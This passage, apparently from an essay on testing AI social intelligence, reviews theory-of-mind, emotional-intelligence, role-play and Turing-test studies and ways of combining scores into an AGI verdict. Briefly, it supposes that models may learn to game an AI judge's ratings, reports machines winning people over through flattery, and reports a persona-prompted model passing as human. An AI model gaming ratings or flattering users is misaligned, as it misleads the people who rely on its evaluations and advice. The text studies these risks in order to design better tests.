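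A second-order belief is a belief about someone else's belief. Suppose that Sally looks back through a window and sees Anne move the marble, but Anne doesn't notice her. Sally knows that the marble is in the box, but Anne thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket. Higher orders add further layers, as in "she thinks that he thinks that she knows". *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (Street, Siy and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, matched adults on such questions overall and beat them at the sixth order. This is less impressive than it sounds, because people seldom need to reason at that depth and may well get confused by the wording before they lose track of who believes what.

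*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 and two weaker models with about 50 people on each of five tests. GPT-4 and the people both answered nearly all the questions about false beliefs correctly. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, taking hints, and explaining why characters say things that aren't literally true, but worse at recognising a faux pas.

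In one of the faux pas stories, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa comes round and calls them horrible. The key question is whether Lisa knew that the curtains were new, and the expected answer is no. GPT-4 correctly explained that Jill would be hurt, but it usually answered that the story didn't make clear what Lisa knew, which is strictly true. When the researchers asked which was more *likely*, GPT-4 chose the expected answer every time, so its low score had come from caution. LLaMA2-70B, a weaker model, had scored higher than people on the original question, apparently because it tended to assume that characters were ignorant. A test can detect this bias by including stories where the answer is yes, such as one in which Lisa helped to choose the curtains.

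The published stories were probably in GPT-4's training data, as *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote new ones with the same logic but different content, and GPT-4 did no worse on them. This shows that GPT-4 was not simply recalling memorised wording, but it could still have learned the usual plot.

### Altered stories

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, checked whether an earlier model, GPT-3.5, had done that. It had passed a test in which Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", can't see inside, and believes the label. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95 per cent probability that Sam thinks it contains chocolate. When the story instead said that Sam couldn't read, the figure was 98 per cent. In a story like Sally's, GPT-3.5 predicted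 that the person who had moved the object would believe it was still in the old place.

Ullman argues that a few such failures should outweigh many passes. If a machine answers a hundred small multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised a table instead of learning to multiply. The argument is good, but it needs a human comparison. Strachan and colleagues gave altered stories of this kind to 757 people, who failed on half of the alterations, so an alteration should count heavily against a machine only if people can handle it.

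Newer models are much harder to fool. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude and other reasoning models on new stories that used seven of Ullman's alterations. The models mostly succeeded on five of the alterations and almost always failed on the other two. In one of the harder stories, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Anyone coming back into the room would see the flower at once, but Claude called this a classic false-belief task and predicted that Adu would look on the chest.

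De Haan and colleagues suspect that the models fail here because they can't picture the room. Claude's other mistakes fit this explanation. In one story, a bag of flour explodes all over a kitchen, and a father walks in and remarks how clean everything is. Claude considered sarcasm but answered that the father hadn't noticed the flour. A failure like this has more to do with 3D reasoning than with understanding people.

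A model that loses track of events can also appear to misunderstand people. According to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), leading models still score below people on harder benchmarks, which have longer chains of events and more characters. But their scores rose substantially when separate software kept track of what had happened. A tester should therefore ask what happened and what each character could see before asking what anyone believes. If the model gets the events right but the belief wrong, the problem is its theory of mind.

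The choice of questions can also make models look worse, as with *Humanity's First Exam*. *AwarenessBench* (2026) dropped every theory-of-mind question that three older models had all answered correctly, which left 156 questions.

### Emotional intelligence tests

Theory-of-mind stories mostly test reasoning about what people believe, while emotional intelligence tests cover what people feel and what would help them. *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) reports how six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, scored on five of these emotional intelligence tests. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the people in the studies that originally validated the tests.

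| What the test asks | People (%) | Models (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which emotion someone probably feels, or what caused it | 60 | 78 | 18 |
| Which two emotions someone feels, from a longer description | 67 | 85 | 18 |
| Which action would be most effective for someone in difficulty | 52 | 78 | 26 |
| What you would think if something upset you at work | 56 | 86 | 30 |
| What you would do if a colleague or client were upset | 45 | 75 | 30 |

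The models' lead over people is largest on the two tests that ask people about themselves. In one question, your boss complains about neglected work just after you have finished an important project. Remembering the client's praise is a healthy reaction, and deciding that the boss is always unfair is not. A person may know this and still admit to brooding. A model has no experience with a boss to report, so it only has to give the recommended answer. The tests of recognising emotions are a fairer comparison, and the models still scored 18 points higher on those.

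A high score means agreement with an answer key drawn from experts or psychological theories. The human samples were English-speaking and included many students. In one question, a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before you have a meeting. Whether to cancel the meeting, arrive late or promise to talk another day depends on how serious it is to keep people waiting, which varies between workplaces and countries. A tester could have local people set the answer key in each place. A machine that gave the same advice in Zurich and Seoul would then lose marks wherever local people disagreed with it.

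Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests. People found them about as difficult overall as the originals, and saw no close resemblance to any original in 88 per cent of the new scenarios. Testers can therefore produce unseen questions with little effort. However, one model may easily predict which answers another model would rate as good.

### Who trusts, owes and outranks whom

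To understand a group, a machine has to understand each member's mind and also know who trusts, owes, outranks or dislikes whom. Some of these relations can be one-sided, as when Chloe trusts Ben but he distrusts her. A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, so trust alone gives 20 relations to track among five people. Each of the five also has a view, possibly mistaken, of all 20, which adds another 100 things to track, and one conversation can change many of them.

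Nobody remembers all this as a list. People rely instead on knowing what sort of relationship they are looking at. The anthropologist Alan Fiske proposed in the early 1990s that people everywhere build their relationships from four models:

- In communal sharing, people treat something as belonging to all of them, as a family does with the food in the fridge.
- In authority ranking, some people have precedence over others and usually owe them protection in return.
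- In equality matching, people keep things even by taking turns or returning favours.
- In market pricing, they go by prices, wages or other rates.

The same act can mean different things under different models. Offering to pay for dinner is normal in a restaurant but may be an insult at your mother's table. Many relationships mix several models. Two sisters who run a shop together might share their food, take turns cleaning and pay themselves by the hour.

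Fiske thought that cultures differ mainly in where they apply each model, so a machine could know all four and still have to learn the local rules. The scheme is less useful for trust and dislike, which a tester needs to ask about separately, because two colleagues can take turns scrupulously and still loathe each other.

Researchers have done little to test machines on social understanding and interaction. Even the simpler task of working out how two speakers are connected from their conversation remains underexplored, according to *Who Are They to Each Other?* (2026).

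### Five people and a secret

An invented example shows what a test could look like. Amara owns a restaurant. Ben is the head chef, Chloe and Dev cook under him, and Elena does the accounts. Ben and Chloe are old friends, Chloe owes Dev £500, and Elena dislikes Ben. Ben tells only Chloe that he is going to open a rival restaurant, and promises that she will run its kitchen.

A week later, Chloe overhears Ben telling Dev about the new restaurant and offering him the same job. Ben doesn't notice her. Chloe feels betrayed and tells Elena everything, on condition that Elena doesn't reveal who told her. The tester asks the same questions before and after these events.

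| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows about the new restaurant? | Ben, Chloe | Ben, Chloe, Dev, Elena |
| Who does Ben think knows? | Ben, Chloe | Ben, Chloe, Dev |
| Is Chloe on Ben's side? | Yes | No |
| Does Ben think Chloe is on his side? | Yes | Yes |
| Does Dev know that Chloe knows? | No | The story doesn't say |

A machine gets a point for a row only if both answers are right. A machine that never updates its picture of the group scores one out of five, for the row about what Ben thinks of Chloe. A machine that assumes everybody knows what it knows also scores one, but for the row about whether Chloe is on Ben's side. The pattern of errors therefore helps show what went wrong. The tester could also change one detail by having Ben see Chloe standing in the doorway. Ben now has good reason to doubt her loyalty, and a machine that has only learned that characters in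 such stories stay ignorant will miss this.

Some questions have no single right answer, such as whether Chloe will now hurry to repay Dev. The tester could put these to 100 people and ask the machine to predict how the answers divide. Culture matters too, because some people would see Chloe as loyal to Amara and others would see her as a sneak.

The machine should also have to act. Suppose that Elena asks it to draft a warning to Amara that doesn't expose Chloe. The draft has to mention the rival restaurant but leave out Ben's promise to Chloe, because only Chloe could have revealed that. *SOTOPIA-TOM* (YS, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to score such tasks. In each of its 160 workplace scenarios, three to five AI agents hold different facts and can send public or private messages. The four parts of the score measure whether agents share what they should, ask the right colleague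 for what they lack, get it quickly, and keep secrets. The total is the geometric mean of the parts, so a zero for any part makes the total zero. If the draft scored 0.9 on three parts but zero for secrecy because it exposed Chloe completely, its total would be zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it about 0.68.

The best model tested, GPT-5, scored 62 per cent. A common failure was revealing information in the wrong place, as when an agent playing a personnel officer told the whole group that a particular employee was on protected leave. Prompting GPT-4o, an older model, to track what the others believed raised its score from 15 to 40 per cent and reduced its serious leaks. But every agent in a scenario was a copy of the same model, no people took part, and office workers also send messages to the wrong people, so the 62 per cent score doesn't show how far GPT-5 is from human level.

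### Role-play and AI judges

SOTOPIA-TOM builds on an older role-play test for pairs. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *SOTOPIA*, created 90 scenarios and 40 characters with personalities, secrets and private goals. In one scenario a buyer wants an antique chair for $80 and the seller wants $90. The two players take turns to speak, gesture or act, for up to 20 turns, and a judge then scores each of them on seven scales:

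- achieving the goal, believability and gaining knowledge, each from 0 to 10
- the effect on the relationship and on money or other material interests, each from −5 to 5
- keeping secrets and following social rules, each from −10 to 0

On the 20 hardest tasks, people scored about 6 out of 10 for achieving their goals and GPT-4 scored 4.85. GPT-4 haggled poorly. With a target price of $454, it sometimes opened by offering $454, so the price could only go up, whereas a person opened at $400. It also used 45.5 words per turn, compared with 16.8 for people, partly because it kept repeating what the other player had just said. These results are three years old, so they are weak evidence about current models.

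GPT-4 judged most of these games. Zhou and colleagues compared its scores with those of human judges when models were playing. The correlation was 0.71 for achieving goals but only 0.22 for keeping secrets, and when the scores differed, GPT-4's were usually higher. The problem could get worse if developers train models on GPT-4's ratings, as *SOTOPIA-π* (2024) describes, because the models may learn to write what GPT-4 scores highly instead of learning to get on with people.

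AI judges do better with factual questions. The judge in SOTOPIA-TOM, GPT-5.2, had a list of what each agent was allowed to tell whom, and only had to find violations in the transcript. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its decisions and found 94.7 per cent correct. It therefore seems reasonable to let an AI judge check whether a machine leaked Chloe's secret, but the person playing Chloe should judge whether she felt respected.

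### Five minutes with a stranger

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) describes the best-known recent version of Turing's imitation game with human judges. Jones and Bergen recruited 284 students and online workers. Each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, and the machine won if the judge picked it as the human. A machine that judges couldn't tell from people would win half of its games.

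GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games when its instructions included a persona, and 36 per cent when they didn't. Meta's LLaMA-3.1 won 56 per cent with the persona and 38 per cent without it. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, won 23 per cent. The persona was an introverted 19-year-old who liked internet culture, used slang, usually replied in fewer than five words and didn't pretend to know much.

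Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying five prompts on seven models. They see no point in asking whether the model or the prompt's writer deserves the credit, since developers could train a model to behave this way without a prompt. That is fair in a test of whether machines can pass for people. In a test of general ability, though, the persona is part of the harness, and it contains a human's ideas about how to seem human. The three-part test should let a machine use such a persona only if the machine itself chooses it.

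Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of games, more often than they chose the real person, so they must have had a mistaken idea of what people are like. Some picked ELIZA because they didn't expect an AI to be so rude. Jones and Bergen conclude that the game tests how humanlike a machine seems and is not a direct test of intelligence. It does involve some social skill, because 61 per cent of games included small talk and half included questions about opinions, feelings or experiences. But the median game had eight messages, which a machine can get through without remembering a promise, keeping a secret or apologising. Longer games, such as the two-hour version that forecasters use, would test more of these skills.

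### When a good result is not understanding

A negotiator can get a good deal without understanding the other side, for example if the other side is desperate. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap*, looked for studies that had tested understanding directly. In such a study, the machine or the experimenter chooses what to do, a model forecasts how a real person will respond, and the researchers compare the forecast with the response. Of 106 works with an evaluation they could classify, only two did this in their main evaluation, one on tutoring and one on trust in robots. None of the 25 works on language models included such an experiment.

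Jiang and Wang propose a test for negotiation but have not yet run it. At a chosen moment, the machine can either make a concession or repeat its offer with a reason. It first records its estimate of how likely the person is to accept in each case, and a coin toss then decides which message the person gets. The coin toss matters because negotiators often concede when a deal is already close. A model trained on ordinary transcripts could therefore treat concessions as a cause of agreement when they merely come before it.

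Each forecast is scored by its error, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. Suppose the machine gives a concession an 80 per cent chance of working with a particular person, and the person accepts. Its error is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, while a simple rule that concessions work 60 per cent of the time has an error of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If the person refuses, the errors are 0.64 for the machine and 0.36 for the simple rule. To pass, the machine has to have a lower average error over many people than both this rule and a forecast that ignores which message each person received.

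The same design could distinguish a machine that understands people from one that only flatters them. Praise often works, so a machine that has learned only to praise people may be persuasive and popular. Schlegel and colleagues cite a study in which raters found ChatGPT's replies to patients' questions more empathetic than doctors'. These ratings are evidence that the replies were pleasant to read, which is useful in itself, but a warm tone can earn high ratings without any insight into the particular patient. If the coin toss chose between praise and a frank objection, a machine that knew only that praise usually works would do no better than the simple rule, while one that understood people would predict who would find the praise irritating.

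Accurate forecasts don't guarantee good behaviour either. In the tutoring study that Jiang and Wang found, a model that predicted learners better led to a teaching policy with worse results, so a tester has to measure both forecasts and behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that models cooperate readily but coordinate poorly, and that neither larger models nor standard ways of adding reasoning reliably help.

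### Meetings, memory and months

Real groups last longer than a negotiation, and several people talk at once. For *TIDES*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) recorded 12 teams of students at Korean universities for 6 to 12 weeks as they worked on course projects. After each meeting, the students rated one another on dominance, sociability and focus on the task. The answers about who played which role therefore came from the team members rather than from an expert or an AI judge.

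Lee and colleagues trained a small model on nine of the teams and tested it on two others. It correctly predicted who would speak next 64.5 per cent of the time, about 14 percentage points better than a simple statistical rule. But when it wrote the next remark, human judges generally preferred the untrained version's. Following a conversation and contributing to it are evidently different skills, at least for this model. In a separate analysis of individual teams, most of the improvement came within the first three or four meetings, which suggests that a machine could adapt to a new group fairly quickly.

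*MultiTalk* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests contributions more directly by giving a speech model the role of a named participant in a recording of a real meeting. It scores the model on skills rarely needed in a conversation between two people, such as handling a disagreement among several others and addressing each listener appropriately. But the recording can't react to what the model says, so the benchmark tests a single contribution better than it tests the consequences.

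Memory is another obstacle. In *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) test memory systems with questions whose answers depend on who is asking and on who said what to whom. They conclude that current systems lose much of this information when they store a conversation. A machine that relies on such a system might remember Chloe's secret but forget that it came from Chloe.

Small failures may build up over time. In *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025), characters meet repeatedly, and earlier episodes affect later ones. Models with a simple form of memory became worse at achieving their goals as the episodes went on, while people continued to do well. A test with only one episode would have missed this decline. Stronger models have appeared since, and a better memory system might remove the decline.

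### A long test with real people

The social part of the test should therefore include weeks of contact with real people. One possible design adds a remote colleague to small teams that already have a project to finish. The colleague is a machine in half of the teams, chosen at random, and a person in the rest. The person must have the same information and tools as the machine, and both communicate only in writing. The developer must not change the model during the test.

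Testers would have to count each team as a single observation, because its members influence one another. *TIDES*, for example, contains 75,971 utterances but only 12 teams. Suppose a tester wants to estimate the share of teams that would choose to work with their remote colleague again. Estimating it to within 10 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence could require 1.96² × 0.25/0.1², or about 96 teams. A comparison group with human remote colleagues would need another 96. Lee and colleagues paid each team about $325, so 192 teams would cost about $62,000, excluding pay for the human colleagues and the staff running the study. That is expensive for a benchmark, though much less than the cost of developing a leading model.

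The tester should record the machine's forecasts of how teammates will respond, whether it keeps promises and confidences, how well the project goes, and what the teammates think of the machine. The teammates should give their opinion at the end and again a month later, when the effect of flattery may have worn off. The test also needs situations where the right thing to do is unwelcome. For example, the tester could give the machine information showing that the team's favourite plan won't work, then see whether it tells the team and whether they are still willing to talk to it afterwards.

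Ordinary teamwork may contain too little conflict to test how a machine deals with it. In *TIDES*, only 0.6 per cent of utterances counted as socially negative. A tester could run more teams or add role-play in which everyone knows the quarrel is invented. It would be wrong to start a real quarrel secretly or to plant a secret that could damage someone.

Consent is harder to handle here than in a five-minute game. The people in Jones and Bergen's study knew that one of their two partners was a machine. Someone who has confided in a colleague for two months could feel badly deceived on learning that the colleague was a machine. The tester should therefore tell every team member at the start who will read the messages, that the colleague may be a machine, and when they will learn the truth. Jiang and Wang would also show people the possible messages when they consent. The warning may make people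 more guarded, but it affects teams with a human colleague in the same way, so the comparison remains fair.

If one member refuses, the team cannot take part, because a machine in a group conversation reads what everyone writes. Members must also be able to leave later without losing their pay. The messages will also mention people outside the team who have not consented, such as a flatmate somebody complains about. *TIDES* offers a reasonable model. An ethics board approved the study, the researchers removed identifying details, and at least one member of each team checked the transcripts.

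As in the rest of the test, the pass mark can be the performance of the median human colleague. The machine should reach it in understanding individuals, following relationships and working with the team, with a separate result for each. The human colleagues should be ordinary adults, not therapists or diplomats. Some of them will also forget promises and offend people, and the tester should count those failures the same way as the machine's.

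## Combining the scores into a verdict

The three parts of the test produce at least eight results: one for 3D reasoning, three for social interaction, and four for driving (city streets, freeways, bad weather and the 200 trips). These have to be combined into a single yes or no, and the answer can depend on the rule used to combine them. The most detailed published attempt to add abilities up into a measure of AGI leaves out driving, but it shows most of the problems that such a rule has to solve.

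### The ten-domain AGI score

Hendrycks and colleagues count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To work out what such an adult can do, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Psychologists developed it over more than a century by giving people many different tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people did well. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning, and each of these into narrow ones.

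The AGI score has ten domains based on this theory, each worth 10 points out of 100. Hendrycks and colleagues split each domain's points among narrower abilities. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth 2 points each, one for basic ability and one for proficiency. A model earns both arithmetic points if it correctly answers more than 95 per cent of a standard set of school word problems without having memorised the answers. The total is the sum of all the points, but no domain can contribute more than 10, so a model earns nothing extra for superhuman calculus.

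| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
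| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

An early version gave GPT-5 a score of 58. In August 2026, the score's website still listed only these two models, although AI has improved a great deal since GPT-5. On an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162.5. That index can't be converted into an AGI score, but a current model would almost certainly score well above 57.

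### Where the three abilities fit

Theory of mind is worth 2 points under reasoning, and GPT-5 earned both. Some other social skills count towards other domains. For example, recognising emotions in faces comes under visual processing. The score doesn't cover working with a group for weeks.

Visual reasoning, which includes mentally rotating and folding shapes, is also worth 2 points, and searching a complicated image, such as a maze, is worth 1. Keeping track of one's location is one of four tasks that share the 4 points for visual working memory. GPT-5 earned nothing for visual reasoning or for searching images, but it was closer to human performance than a zero suggests. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) reports that it scored 70.8 per cent on part of a spatial reasoning benchmark on which people average 88.9.

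A system with no theory of mind and no visual reasoning could therefore score 96 out of 100. The same system would fail badly on a three-part test that gives a third of the marks each to social interaction and 3D reasoning.

The AGI score doesn't include driving. Hendrycks and colleagues left out physical abilities because they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". They put physical work in a separate category, "replacement AI", meaning AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people. The closest the AGI score comes to driving is two reaction-time tests worth 1 point each, and GPT-5 earned neither point.

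### Whether the parts deserve equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues gave the domains equal weights because they did not know which abilities matter most in a machine, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. In people, reasoning tests predict performance on many other tasks, but this may not be true of AI.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that weighting all abilities equally is itself a strong claim. A slow system can still learn and reason, but one that cannot store anything new will never build on its experience, so the two failures should not lower the score equally. Reynolds suggests basing the weights mainly on how closely each ability is tied to general intelligence in people. One illustrative set gives reasoning 14 per cent, mathematics 13, speed 6 and memory storage 7.

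Those weights do not solve the problem that Reynolds raises. They reduce storage from 10 per cent of the score to 7, so a system that cannot learn at all loses fewer points than before. They also raise GPT-5's score, calculated from its published profile, from 57 to about 64, because they favour the school subjects it is already good at.

Other researchers have chosen very different weights. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes a generality score in which sensory and motor ability counts for half. A model with no sensory or motor ability and full marks in everything else would score 0.5 out of 1, whereas a lack of motor skill alone does not lower the AGI score. Deriving the weights statistically does not avoid the problem. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) extracts a single general factor from five benchmarks. On that factor, GPT-4 scores 58 and o1-preview, a 2024 model,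 scores 100, which only means that it was the best model in the sample. All five benchmarks test knowledge, mathematics, science or programming.

### Four rules for combining three scores

Suppose a system scores 10 for 3D reasoning, 95 for driving and 90 for social interaction, and the pass mark is 60. The table shows the result under four rules, and what happens if the developer improves one ability.

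| Rule | Calculation | Result | If 3D reasoning rises to 20 | If driving rises to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | (10 + 95 + 90)/3 | 65 | 68 | 67 |
| Geometric mean | (10 × 95 × 90)^(1/3) | 44 | 56 | 45 |
| Harmonic mean | 3/(1/10 + 1/95 + 1/90) | 25 | 42 | 25 |
| Pass on every part | 10 is below 60 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The arithmetic mean lets a high score on one part make up for a low score on another. The system passes with 65, the same score as one that gets 65 on every part, although it can barely reason about space. A system with a zero on one part and full marks on the other two would also pass, with an average of 67. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) describes the same fault in indices of national wellbeing, where a country with uneven results can score as well as one with balanced results.

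The geometric and harmonic means reduce this effect without removing it. With 10 for 3D reasoning, the system could not score above 46 on the geometric mean or 25 on the harmonic mean, however well it did on the other two tests. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which measures something different, recommends comparing the arithmetic and geometric means, because a large gap shows that strong scores are making up for a weak one.

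The geometric mean is also very sensitive to what counts as zero. Suppose the 3D part consists of four-option multiple-choice questions and the system guesses every answer. If the tester corrects for guessing, the system scores 0 and its geometric mean is 0. Without the correction, it scores about 25 and its geometric mean is 60.

Requiring a pass on every part avoids the need to choose weights. It is the right rule for the three-part test because the test is meant to establish whether a machine has human-level competence at all three abilities, and a machine that scores 10 for 3D reasoning does not.

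The rule would be harder to defend as a definition of intelligence. A blind person would fail any test that required a pass in visual processing, and nobody concludes that blind people lack general intelligence. Failing one part therefore shows only that the machine cannot do everything most people can, not that it lacks general intelligence.

The tester has to announce their chosen rule before seeing the scores. The developer of the system in the example would argue for the arithmetic mean. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) checked the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held up under definitions based on task performance, but not under definitions based on human psychology or on how efficiently a system learns.

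### The coherence-based measure

A system has a jagged profile when its abilities are far above the human level in some areas and below it in others. GPT-5, for example, gets full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 could still have a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, builds the penalty for jaggedness into the score itself. The measure uses the fact that the three means in the table belong to one family:

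*M*ₚ = ((*x*₁^p + *x*₂^p + ... + *x*ₙ^p)/*n*)^(1/p).

Here the *x*s are the scores, *n* is the number of scores, and *p* controls how much a high score can make up for a low one. The formula gives the arithmetic mean when *p* is 1 and the harmonic mean when *p* is −1. It approaches the geometric mean as *p* goes to 0 and the lowest score as *p* goes to −∞. Fourati calculates *M*ₚ for every *p* from −1 to 1 and takes the average.

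If a system scores 65 on every part, *M*ₚ is 65 for every *p*, so its coherence score is 65. In the example, *M*ₚ falls from 65 to 25 as *p* decreases, and the coherence score is about 44.

Applied to the published domain scores, the measure reduced GPT-4's overall score from 27 to 7 and GPT-5's from 58 (the early figure) to 24. Most of GPT-5's drop comes from its zero for memory storage. If that score rose to 30 per cent and nothing else changed, GPT-5's arithmetic mean would rise by only 3 points, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55.

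GPT-5's score of 16 is partly an artefact of the number used in place of zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. Using one billionth instead would give GPT-5 about 8, and one hundredth would give it about 39. Nobody can measure an ability finely enough to choose between these values. The coherence score is less sensitive to this choice because it averages over many values of *p*, but the range of *p* is also a matter of judgement.

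Fourati supports the measure with GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, where two versions scored about 18 and 10 per cent, closer to 24 than to 58. This is weak evidence, because a score on one set of puzzles need not match a score for general intelligence. It is even weaker now that GPT-5.6 has scored over 90 per cent on the same benchmark, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. Few people would say that GPT-5.6 is 90 per cent of the way to AGI.

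The penalty also depends on how finely someone divides the abilities. When Fourati applied a weighted geometric mean within the reasoning domain, GPT-5's score fell from 70 to 19 per cent because it had failed one task worth a single point. By the same method, an adult with no ear for music would score close to zero for auditory processing, however well they understood speech.

The coherence score is therefore useful for comparing unfinished systems, since developers can raise it by fixing the worst weakness. It is less suitable for a verdict, because readers cannot tell from a score of 44 which part failed.

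### When an able system fails

Requiring a pass on every part creates the opposite error. Suppose a system is good enough at all three abilities, but bad luck with the tasks makes it fail each part one time in ten. If these failures are independent, it passes all three parts only 73 per cent of the time (0.9³). If the tester requires a pass on all eight results, each with the same error rate, it passes only 43 per cent of the time.

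The errors may not be independent. A system that passes each part 90 per cent of the time would also pass all three 90 per cent of the time if the same fault in the harness caused every failure, but only 70 per cent of the time if failures never coincided.

Letting a system retake each failed part once, with new tasks, helps both systems that should pass and systems that should fail. If a system has a 90 per cent chance of passing each part, a retake raises that to 99 per cent, and its chance of passing all three rises from 73 to 97 per cent. If another system does as well on the other two parts but lacks 3D reasoning, and has a 10 per cent chance of passing that part by luck, retakes raise its chance of passing the whole test from about 8 to about 19 per cent.

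Longer tests reduce both errors. Four times as many independent tasks would halve the random error in each score. The able system would then pass each part about 99.5 per cent of the time and all three about 98 per cent of the time. The system without 3D reasoning would pass the whole test less than 1 per cent of the time. More tasks would not change the odds for a system whose ability is exactly at the pass mark in every part, which would still pass each part half the time and the whole test one time in eight.

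The tester should therefore allow a third verdict, "undecided", when a system's margin of error on any part includes the pass mark, and keep testing that part. A rule that lets a system miss one part, like the eight-out-of-ten rule for Marcus and Brundage's tasks, would also help systems that fail a part by chance, but it would let a machine pass without being able to drive.

### One system or several

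In late 2026 a company might come closer to passing the test by entering a robotaxi for driving, a chatbot for social interaction and a robot for 3D reasoning. Whether this should count depends on how the test defines a "system".

Some researchers think general intelligence could consist of many specialized parts. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) argues that an "archipelago" of narrow expert modules would be genuinely intelligent, even with no single principle uniting them. On this view, human expertise is also brittle and transfers poorly between fields, so a standard of intelligence that demanded more of machines would exclude most human achievement.

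In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that delegate tasks to one another. To write a financial report, for example, one agent could have a second find company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth analyse them, then write up the results itself. None of the four could produce the report alone. Companies have a reason to build such networks because specialist agents are often cheaper than one model that does everything. Anyone worried about what AI could do would be unwise to ignore a network just because none of its members is an AGI.

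This argument supports counting agents that work together, but not adding up the scores of separate products. Tomašev and colleagues would recognise a patchwork AGI by its ability to routinely solve tasks that no member could solve alone, across a wide enough range of abilities. A robotaxi and a chatbot that have never communicated with each other do not meet that condition.

The comparison with humans is another reason to require one system to pass every part. The pass marks come from individuals, each of whom can drive, find their way around a kitchen and notice that a friend is upset. If a company may choose a different machine for each part, it would be fair to choose a different person for each part too. The pass mark would then be close to the best person's score on each task, which is much harder to reach.

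One system should therefore have to pass every part of the test. To check that it is one system, the tester could add tasks that need all three abilities at once. For example, the system might have to collect an anxious passenger from an unfamiliar address, work out whether their folded wheelchair and two suitcases will fit in the boot, and change the route when the passenger becomes carsick. Separate products would fail such a task even if each had passed its own part.

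### A general model that calls on specialists

A general model that talks to people itself but uses a specialist program to drive is a harder case. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) accepts that a general agent might be just a scheduler for specialised ones, in which case the intelligence belongs to the whole system.

Reynolds is stricter, and proposes testing a model with all its tools, then with damaged tools, then with none. Under this test, a tool extends a real ability if performance falls by less than 20 points at each step. If performance collapses, the tool was replacing an ability that the model lacked. A general model that cannot steer without its driving program would fail.

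The check is useful for tools such as search engines, but it is too strict for permanent components. Damage to the visual parts of the brain can leave a person blind, but we don't conclude that their sight was never their own. If a company always supplies the driving program with the model, the tester has no good reason to remove the program before deciding whether the system passes.

The general model should still have to be in charge, rather than only pass on messages. It should take the passenger's instructions, decide when to use the driving program, and detect when the program is wrong. A tester could check this with a road that has flooded since the program's map was made. If the passenger mentions the flood but the program starts to continue along the road, the general model should intervene.

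The company would have to enter the same version of the whole system for every part and tell the tester which component did what. The tester should also publish the general model's results without the specialist components. If only the combination passes, the verdict applies only to the combination, and the company could not claim it for the general model when it runs alone in a chat window. The stricter version of the driving part measures how quickly a general model learns to drive, so the company could not use a ready-made driving program there.

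## Using the test in a forecast

To forecast when a machine will pass the three-part test, people need a question with resolution criteria, a date, a source for the result and a judge for doubtful cases. The last prediction for the next 12 months in the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report 2026* is just "AGI 2027", with no resolution criteria. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that Benaich does not define AGI, so nobody knows how to grade the prediction next year. The omission is odd because the report grades its old predictions, and when a prediction has several conditions, it counts all of them, not just the easiest. Of last year's ten predictions, two were right, five partly right and three wrong.

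### Two questions on Metaculus

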